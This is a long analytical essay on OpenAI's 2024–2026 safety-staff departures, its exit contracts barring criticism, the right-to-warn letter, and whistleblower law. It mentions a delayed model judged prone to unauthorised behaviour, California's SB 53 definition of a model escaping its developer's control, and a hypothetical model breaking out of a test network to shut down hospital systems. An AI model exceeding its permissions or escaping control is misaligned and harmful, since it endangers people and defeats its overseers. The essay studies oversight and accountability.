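Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research, but had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended his posts by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman,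 2024).

OpenAI then told the rest of the Superalignment team that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. An article in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported the company's more favourable account, that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may find it easier to influence that model. They may also find it harder to spend years on a problem that no current product has, and the separate team existed to make that long-term work possible.

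Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. Besides Sutskever and Leike, those who left included OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers. Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up", but acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. Schulman gave a different reason when he left for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not why he was leaving.

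Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered the danger to humanity overhyped and would not see a smaller AGI safety staff as a great loss. But Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had also produced some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models, for example to stop them writing malware.

In October Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left after six years. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team at the same time. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that its members worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI offered the members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue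 the work she wanted to do, so she left too.

### What OpenAI did next

Each of the company's main steps can be checked for a visible effect on a product or on research.

| Step | Date | Effect on a product or research decision |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Greg Brockman promise to keep strengthening safety work | May 2024 | None visible |
| OpenAI closes the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Ended a separate research programme, the opposite of what Leike wanted |
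| OpenAI creates a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations | May 2024 | None visible at first |
| The committee becomes independent of management and can delay releases | September 2024 | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
| OpenAI closes the AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Ended another separate group; some of its work moved elsewhere |

Altman and Brockman made their promise in direct reply to Leike. Kahn described their approach as putting much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This was a different research priority from the one Leike had resigned over.

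The safety committee is the most substantial of these steps. Altman sat on it at first, so management was partly supervising itself. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become an independent board committee with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported for The Verge. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI security, became its chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns covered the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI, well beyond threats to human existence.

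In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position through agreements with OpenAI. They had been reviewing the company's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under the agreements, safety decisions must take precedence over financial interests, and Kolter may attend the commercial board's meetings and see its safety information, according to UNB. Kolter said the agreements confirmed his committee's power to delay or block a release.

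He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, did not name the models or give the length of any delay. If OpenAI complied both times, the committee changed at least two product decisions.

The departures deserve only limited credit for that. In 2024 the committee was a procedural concession, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks after Leike's criticism. No record has emerged of why the company created it, and OpenAI was also facing public criticism that month over a synthetic voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. The only known evidence connecting the resignations to the committee is that they came first. The evidence connecting them to the later delays is weaker still, because regulators had strengthened the committee in the meantime.

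OpenAI also slowed development of a model called Astra in August 2026, after the company's tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's preparedness framework required the slowdown. OpenAI published the framework in 2023, before Leike or Kokotajlo left, so their resignations cannot have caused the company to create it.

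### Did OpenAI become more uniform?

Kokotajlo thought that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence inside OpenAI even before many of them left. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. He also warned of groupthink, arguing that what counts as a reasonable view in a company depends on what most people there believe and what they stand to gain.

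The numbers fit his warning, but they are small. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 researchers working on long-term safety were about 4% of the company. If 14 of them left and nothing else changed, the remaining 16 would be about 2%. Losing 14 people barely changes the average opinion among hundreds of employees, but it matters in meetings where somebody has to argue for compute or for a delay. The board changed more sharply, and Campbell was concerned that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Kolter's appointment in August 2024 partly filled that gap.

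Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in 2026 and that other teams had taken over some of the research from the two teams the company closed. His figure includes staff who build guardrails, write rules for models and investigate misuse, while Kokotajlo counted only those working on the long-term risks of AGI. Kolter's figure therefore does not establish that OpenAI replaced the people Kokotajlo counted.

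Better evidence that dissent survived comes from September 2026, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The company had also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in February 2026. Employees who object to a particular model can evidently still be heard. But a company whose staff test each model carefully could still have nobody left who doubts that it should be building the next one.

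Achiam, one of the best-known safety researchers who stayed, led a six-person Mission Alignment team. OpenAI closed it in February 2026 after 16 months, as the Intelligibberish blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* noted. He then became chief futurist, studying how AI affects society, the economy and security. He told the court that he held a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. He once challenged Musk in front of the whole staff and may well still speak his mind, but employees with stakes that large have a reason to judge the company kindly. Most of the people who say the company has narrowed have left it, and they have that decision to justify. Their claim is plausible for long-term safety research but unproven for the company as a whole.

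### Influence from outside

These researchers continued their careers in AI safety after leaving. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Schulman left Anthropic in early 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI until November 2024, also joined Thinking Machines Lab.

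A researcher who cannot get compute from one employer and gets it from another gains influence over research. OpenAI can use any method its former staff publish elsewhere, but it does not have to, and they no longer attend the meetings where it decides how long to test a model or when to release it. Whether leaving was worthwhile therefore depends on whether the researcher wanted to advance safety research in general or to restrain OpenAI.

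Some former employees tried to restrain OpenAI through people outside the company. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote to the legislator who wrote SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill the following month. In 2025 "The OpenAI Files", a report by two watchdog groups, drew on insiders' accounts and called for changes in the company's leadership and oversight (Fortune, 2025). Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably done some good inside OpenAI but wished he had left sooner.

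Anonymous sources made the most specific disclosure of the period, about the missing compute. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both, and OpenAI's exit contracts made that fear reasonable.

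## Exit contracts that barred criticism of OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI expected people who resigned to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The promise was confidential, so the public and many OpenAI employees did not know about it. Once the terms became public, the company dropped most of them within a week.

### What a departing employee had to sign

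OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are rights to a share of its profits, and managed them through holding companies called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), anyone who left had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI could decide what its release contained, and employees typically saw the wording only when they left.

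The release that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing employees settled legal claims and also barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This nondisparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. Another clause required employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever", with a few legal exceptions, from everyone but a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Anyone who violated these clauses owed OpenAI damages and could also lose their equity. In return for signing, employees kept the equity units they had already earned and got nothing new.

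The release also became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Anyone who missed that deadline would have needed a new copy from OpenAI before the 60 days ran out. One departing employee asked for another week to review the release, and a company representative replied that it had to be signed within seven days, according to emails that Vox published. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

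OpenAI could also stop people who kept their units from selling them. They could sell only in tender offers (occasional rounds in which approved investors bought shares), and the company decided who could take part. After one former employee rejected the first release and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him he could not join any future sale unless he signed.

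Even people who signed could sell less of their equity than current staff. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A former employee with $6 million in units would have needed three sales at that limit. Sales took place roughly once a year, so that person would have had to stay on good terms with OpenAI for at least two more years.

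The company could also buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Former employees told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to declare to the tax authorities that the units' fair market value was $0. They asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their equity for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

### What refusing could cost

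Suppose a researcher's family has $400,000 in savings and $1.6 million in vested OpenAI units, which make up 80% of its wealth. If she signs the exit contract, the family keeps the full $2 million, but she can't criticize the company. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, the family has $400,000. If OpenAI only bars her from share sales, the family still has $2 million on paper but can spend only its savings until the company lifts the ban or goes public.

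The threat could work even if OpenAI seldom carried it out. If she puts the chance of cancellation at one in four, refusing to sign costs her $400,000 on average, as much as the family's entire savings. Even at a 1% chance, she would lose $16,000 on average to keep a right to criticise that she might never use.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, faced this choice and refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later, though he had no particular disclosure in mind. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

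Few others are known to have refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. It noted that some former employees had gone on to work in AI policy or AI safety testing, where outsiders could easily mistake their silence for approval. The number of people the clause silenced is unknown. One signer replied that they had never worried about losing equity and had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. This person thought researchers kept quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements and because a laboratory could stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

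### Six days in May 2024

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the secret exit agreement public in Vox on 17 May, the same day Jan Leike publicly explained why he had resigned. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

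Four days later Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which included the rule on cancelling units, in April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release or lose their units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release itself for OpenAI. Altman's signature does not prove that he read a long corporate agreement closely or knew how colleagues were using it. Kwon has less of an excuse, because his letter was short and stated the threat plainly.

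In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew and how far he was involved, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement". That promise covered Kokotajlo, so by OpenAI's account he never lost the equity he had been prepared to give up.

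### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

The May announcement left OpenAI in control of share sales, and former employees kept pressing the company about them. In June, OpenAI also backed down on most of its rules for those sales, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| Term | Position after June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | OpenAI promised not to, whether or not the person had signed |
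| Nondisparagement | OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff, unless the promise was mutual |
| Limits on share sales | The same for current and former staff, including those at competitors |
| Priority in share sales | Current staff still came first if investors wanted fewer shares than people offered |
| Forced buyout at "fair market value" | OpenAI promised not to enforce it |
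| Confidentiality | Unchanged |

Former employees could now criticise OpenAI using public facts, but they still had to keep non-public information confidential, such as details of its staffing, strategy and internal procedures. People whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them still could not criticise the company. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

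Some of the notices released the recipient from the nondisparagement clause outright, while others said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. The release agreement could be amended only in a document signed by both sides, so one recipient questioned whether an email had any legal force. Another was afraid to announce being released, because that would have revealed that the secret agreement existed, and first asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission.

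Few people seem to have remained bound despite these problems. Only five had publicly confirmed their release when the LessWrong post appeared, but as far as Piper knew, everyone who had signed after 2019 had received a release notice, except those with mutual clauses. People who had left earlier did not reliably get one, but OpenAI released those who asked.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

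A contract that stops people from talking to journalists may be lawful, but American law bars companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In July 2024, The Washington Post (2024) revealed that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements.

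KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). According to the firm, the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It said they also had to keep unlawful agreements confidential and give up the money Congress intended as a reward for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's contracts that contained nondisclosure agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights.

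The 2024 exit release supports some of these allegations better than others. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to any federal agency, which weakens the charges about exceptions and consent, at least for that document. Other contracts covered by the complaint may have been stricter. But the release required former employees to give up any financial recovery from an agency's case. When penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC normally pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. On a $20 million penalty, the waiver would have cost the whistleblower $2 million to $6 million.

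Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August, asking for copies of any revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked permission to talk to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). No SEC finding or penalty over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have examined the complaint without taking action. The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC's chair was dated 1 July, so the complaint did not cause the May reversal.

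### Anthropic's severance agreements

After a public allegation on LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there in July 2024 that his company, too, had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also conceded that some agreements had left it unclear whether signers could reveal that the clause existed.

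By McCandlish's account, Anthropic never tied the clauses to vested equity, so refusing to sign cost employees much less. They lost the severance offer, which is usually extra money for people a company lets go, but kept everything they had earned. Anthropic began removing the terms about a week after OpenAI's reversal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the controversy prompted the review.

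### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI gave up little by conceding. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so a promise not to do it gave up no money. The clauses had been useful mainly for keeping critics quiet without anyone noticing, and the first Vox report largely ended that. V, the value of the decision to the company, had therefore become small in the inequality N × C + R > V. If keeping the clauses was worth $20 million and each departure cost $2 million, more than ten expected departures would have justified dropping them, even with no damage to OpenAI's reputation. Under the same assumptions, it would take more than 150 to justify dropping a $300 million contract.

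The former employees also had proof, in the form of contracts signed by OpenAI executives, which the company could not plausibly deny. The claim that OpenAI had broken its promise of 20% of its compute was easier to dispute, because the company could argue about what the promise meant and the people making the claim were anonymous.

OpenAI's legal position was uncertain. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI could have argued that employees accepted the 60-day rule when they received their units, but they had agreed to sign a release of claims, and a court might not have accepted that this obliged them to stay silent for life. Lawyers also told CNBC that penalising people who joined competitors could expose the company to lawsuits, although one said OpenAI was far from the only company to take a hard line over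 private shares. No court ruled on the release, and OpenAI made a ruling less likely by withdrawing the disputed terms.

The controversy also reached employees who did not object to OpenAI's safety policy, because everyone with equity would eventually leave the company. Six months earlier, nearly all of them had backed Altman against the board, partly to save a share sale, and now the company appeared to threaten their equity. In early June a departing employee wrote in OpenAI's main Slack channel that the leadership's responses had "completely broken" their trust. The employee asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop advanced AI responsibly when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening people who left.

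OpenAI reversed itself mainly because of staff pressure, chiefly from former employees who gave Piper the documents. If, as Kwon said, the company had already noticed the problem, it might have changed the equity provision anyway. But OpenAI had not released anyone from the nondisparagement clause before the story broke. In his first apology, Altman promised only to fix old agreements for former employees who were worried about them and contacted him.

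The change has also lasted more than two years. OpenAI is not known to have restored the clause or cancelled anyone's vested units since. It applied the looser rules to a share sale in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Calcalist reported that former staff could still sell in August 2026, when OpenAI itself bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion.

Leike's criticism had much less effect in the same month. OpenAI closed his team and is not known to have supplied the compute it had promised, which would have taken chips away from products and other research. The cases also differed in other ways, since the exit contracts affected nearly everyone and the evidence about them was stronger. Still, the contrast gives little reason to expect that embarrassment alone would make OpenAI delay a profitable model or give up a large contract. To force such a decision, staff would probably need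 to threaten a loss of comparable size, as they did in November 2023, or get help from customers or regulators.

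## The right-to-warn letter and whistleblower protection

In May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from the nondisparagement clause, but they still could not reveal confidential evidence of danger. Twelve days later, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection if they disclosed such evidence, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024).

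Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Seven signers gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

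Eight of the 13 signers had already left their companies, so the group had little leverage from threatening to resign and had to embarrass the companies or persuade lawmakers. The signers argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable.

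### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four things.

1. No ban on criticism. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity. It would have to remove such clauses from its contracts. OpenAI had just done most of this.
2. An anonymous channel. Current and former staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The process had to be "verifiably anonymous", so a promise not to look up a reporter's identity would not be enough. The company would also have to accept an outside body that could judge technical claims.
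3. Open criticism. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. An employee could tell a journalist that the company was testing its models too hastily, for example, without asking permission.
4. Protection for disclosure as a last resort. A company would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. This would put an exception into every confidentiality agreement, and the employee would be the first to judge whether the other processes had failed.

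### Risks that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. A researcher who thinks a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus often can't point to a statute, as a bank employee who reports fraud can. The signers called ordinary protections insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that one federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about AI safety usually falls outside them.

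Even an employee who can name a violation may lose protection by telling the company first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial misconduct, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only internally, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Yet three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first tried to resolve the problem within their organisation, according to data cited in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

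### Replies and objections

OpenAI said it had already reversed its policy on exit contracts, as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline announced in March 2024 and to its new Safety and Security Committee, which it had set up only a week before the letter, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. No company is known to have adopted all four principles.

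The signers described no particular incident or dangerous model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed to this omission in its title. The signers could reply that they were asking for permission to give such details, but readers still had to take their concern on trust.

One objection to the letter is that a detailed warning can give away trade secrets. The signers accepted this and limited public criticism accordingly. The limit is hard to apply, because a company could call almost any test result a trade secret. A regulator or an independent organisation could read the evidence without publishing it, which is a good reason to have the anonymous channel.

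Security risks are harder to resolve, because an employee who publishes how a model helped with a weapon may help someone else build one. The signers agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. That would leave the decision to one person, who might be wrong about the risk and could not take the information back.

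The right-to-warn letter did not adequately define a "risk-related" concern. Its examples ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so a complaint about almost any product could qualify. Companies could reasonably refuse to waive confidentiality on those terms. California's legislators later chose a much narrower definition that leaves out many serious dangers.

### What the companies adopted

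According to AIWI, no frontier AI company had published its whistleblowing rules until OpenAI released a three-page document in October 2024. A 13-page version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), followed in January 2026. It covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no one has broken a rule. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify them. They may also go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company.

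| What the signers asked for | OpenAI's position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism and no penalty through vested equity | It dropped the standard clause in 2024 and promised not to cancel vested units, but some mutual clauses remain | Mostly |
| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Its own compliance team runs the anonymous line and decides whether the board's safety committee hears of a concern; staff may contact regulators themselves; no independent organisation takes part | Partly |
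| Freedom to raise concerns openly, including in public | It promises to protect debate inside the company and reports to authorities, but makes no general promise about public statements | Partly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | It lists leaks to the media as misconduct; an appendix for the European Union describes limited exceptions under European law | No |

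OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from accusations of misconduct. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the matter, even if the employee still thinks the decision is dangerous. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It could help an employee whose warning never reached senior managers, but it offers little to one whose managers heard the warning and rejected it.

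AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and found that it at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. But AIWI doubted that employees could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. Confidentiality rules also matter, since OpenAI cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

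AIWI also cites research showing that internal whistleblowers bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if going to a regulator is just as risky, so the figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is more dangerous.

Other companies have published less. Anthropic stopped using nondisparagement terms in 2024, which largely meets the letter's demand that companies not ban criticism. It later released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's dangers. Because the reporting policy covers only that one set of rules, it is at most part of the anonymous channel the signers wanted. In November 2026 Google assured its British staff that it would not enforce its nondisparagement clause, which partly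 meets the demand about criticism, but only in Britain. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy, so outsiders could not check their channels against the letter.

OpenAI's policy is a procedural concession that has lasted more than two years. Staff pressure was one of several causes. The anonymous hotline came before the letter, and by October 2024 OpenAI also faced the complaint to the SEC and questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. Companies did not grant the demand that would have hurt them most, protection for publishing confidential information.

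### California's SB 53

California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 when the letter appeared. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the "weak obligations" the letter's signers had described. The governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a successor in September 2025. The committee's analysis of the successor lists Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Lawmakers clearly knew of the letter, but that does not prove the law depended on it.

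California's SB 53 (2025) protects staff at companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 created new violations to report. A company now breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A company above a revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If it skips a test promised in the framework, any employee can report that without having to show a risk of death.

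The second protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law does not protect contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

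A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count either, so the Google staff who opposed the Pentagon contract could not have used this provision against lawful military uses of Gemini.

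Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not protect them if they go to the press. LawAI was unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

The remedies are stronger than the definition. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, taking into account how the retaliation might frighten colleagues, and a company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees. But the state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

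Companies above the revenue threshold must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the report accuses. In AIWI's reading, OpenAI's policy does not commit to the monthly or quarterly updates, though the company may provide them in practice. OpenAI does open its anonymous line to all staff. Anonymity has limits, because if only six people have seen a test result, the company can narrow the source of a report about it to those six.

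### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law comes closer to filling the gap the signers described. It protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or public body, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and can apply when only one person is in danger. New York and Illinois have also passed their own laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

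The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks a company has neglected that duty can report a breach of the law. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox for follow-up questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. The AI Office, which runs the tool, is supposed to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law.

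For the first eight months the tool offered confidentiality but no general protection from retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The directive can also protect people who go public, if nobody acted on an earlier report in time or if the danger is imminent. This is closer than any of the American measures to the signers' demand for protection when they go public as a last resort. But it may do little for someone in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses them under American law.

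In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect people who report violations or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, says the bill would cover current and former employees, with remedies including reinstatement, back pay and damages. Companies could not use advance agreements with staff to force such disputes into private arbitration.

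The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and had not advanced by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, even though 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support it. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. None of these measures is known to have become law by early December 2026.

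### One engineer under each set of rules

An engineer maintains the computers her company uses to test its models. She has seen logs suggesting that the next model could break out of the test network and shut down hospital systems, and she thinks as many as ten people could die. Her managers have read the logs, consider her estimate far too high and plan to release the model. They have followed their published safety framework and have not misled anyone. She warns a government authority, and the company fires her for it.

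| Rules | Is she protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | Probably not | She reports no violation, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general law | Probably | She needs only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger |
| European Union | Possibly | She must have reasonable grounds to think the company is breaching the AI Act |
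| Current federal law | Unclear | No federal statute specifically protects AI safety warnings from private-sector staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably | It covers dangers that break no law |
| OpenAI's policy, if she works there | On paper | The company promises not to retaliate, but she may be unable to enforce the promise |

If she expected 100 deaths, California's SB 53 would protect her only if a court accepted that her job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague on the safety team with the same concern would have a much better claim, and an outside contractor who had run the test would have no claim under that law. But if the company had publicly described its test network as secure and she reasonably believed the company knew it wasn't, she could report the statement as misleading whatever her job was.

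If she went to a newspaper instead, none of the American measures in the table would clearly protect her. In Europe she might be protected if she had already reported the danger and nobody had acted, or if she reasonably believed it was imminent.

### Whether any report has changed a decision

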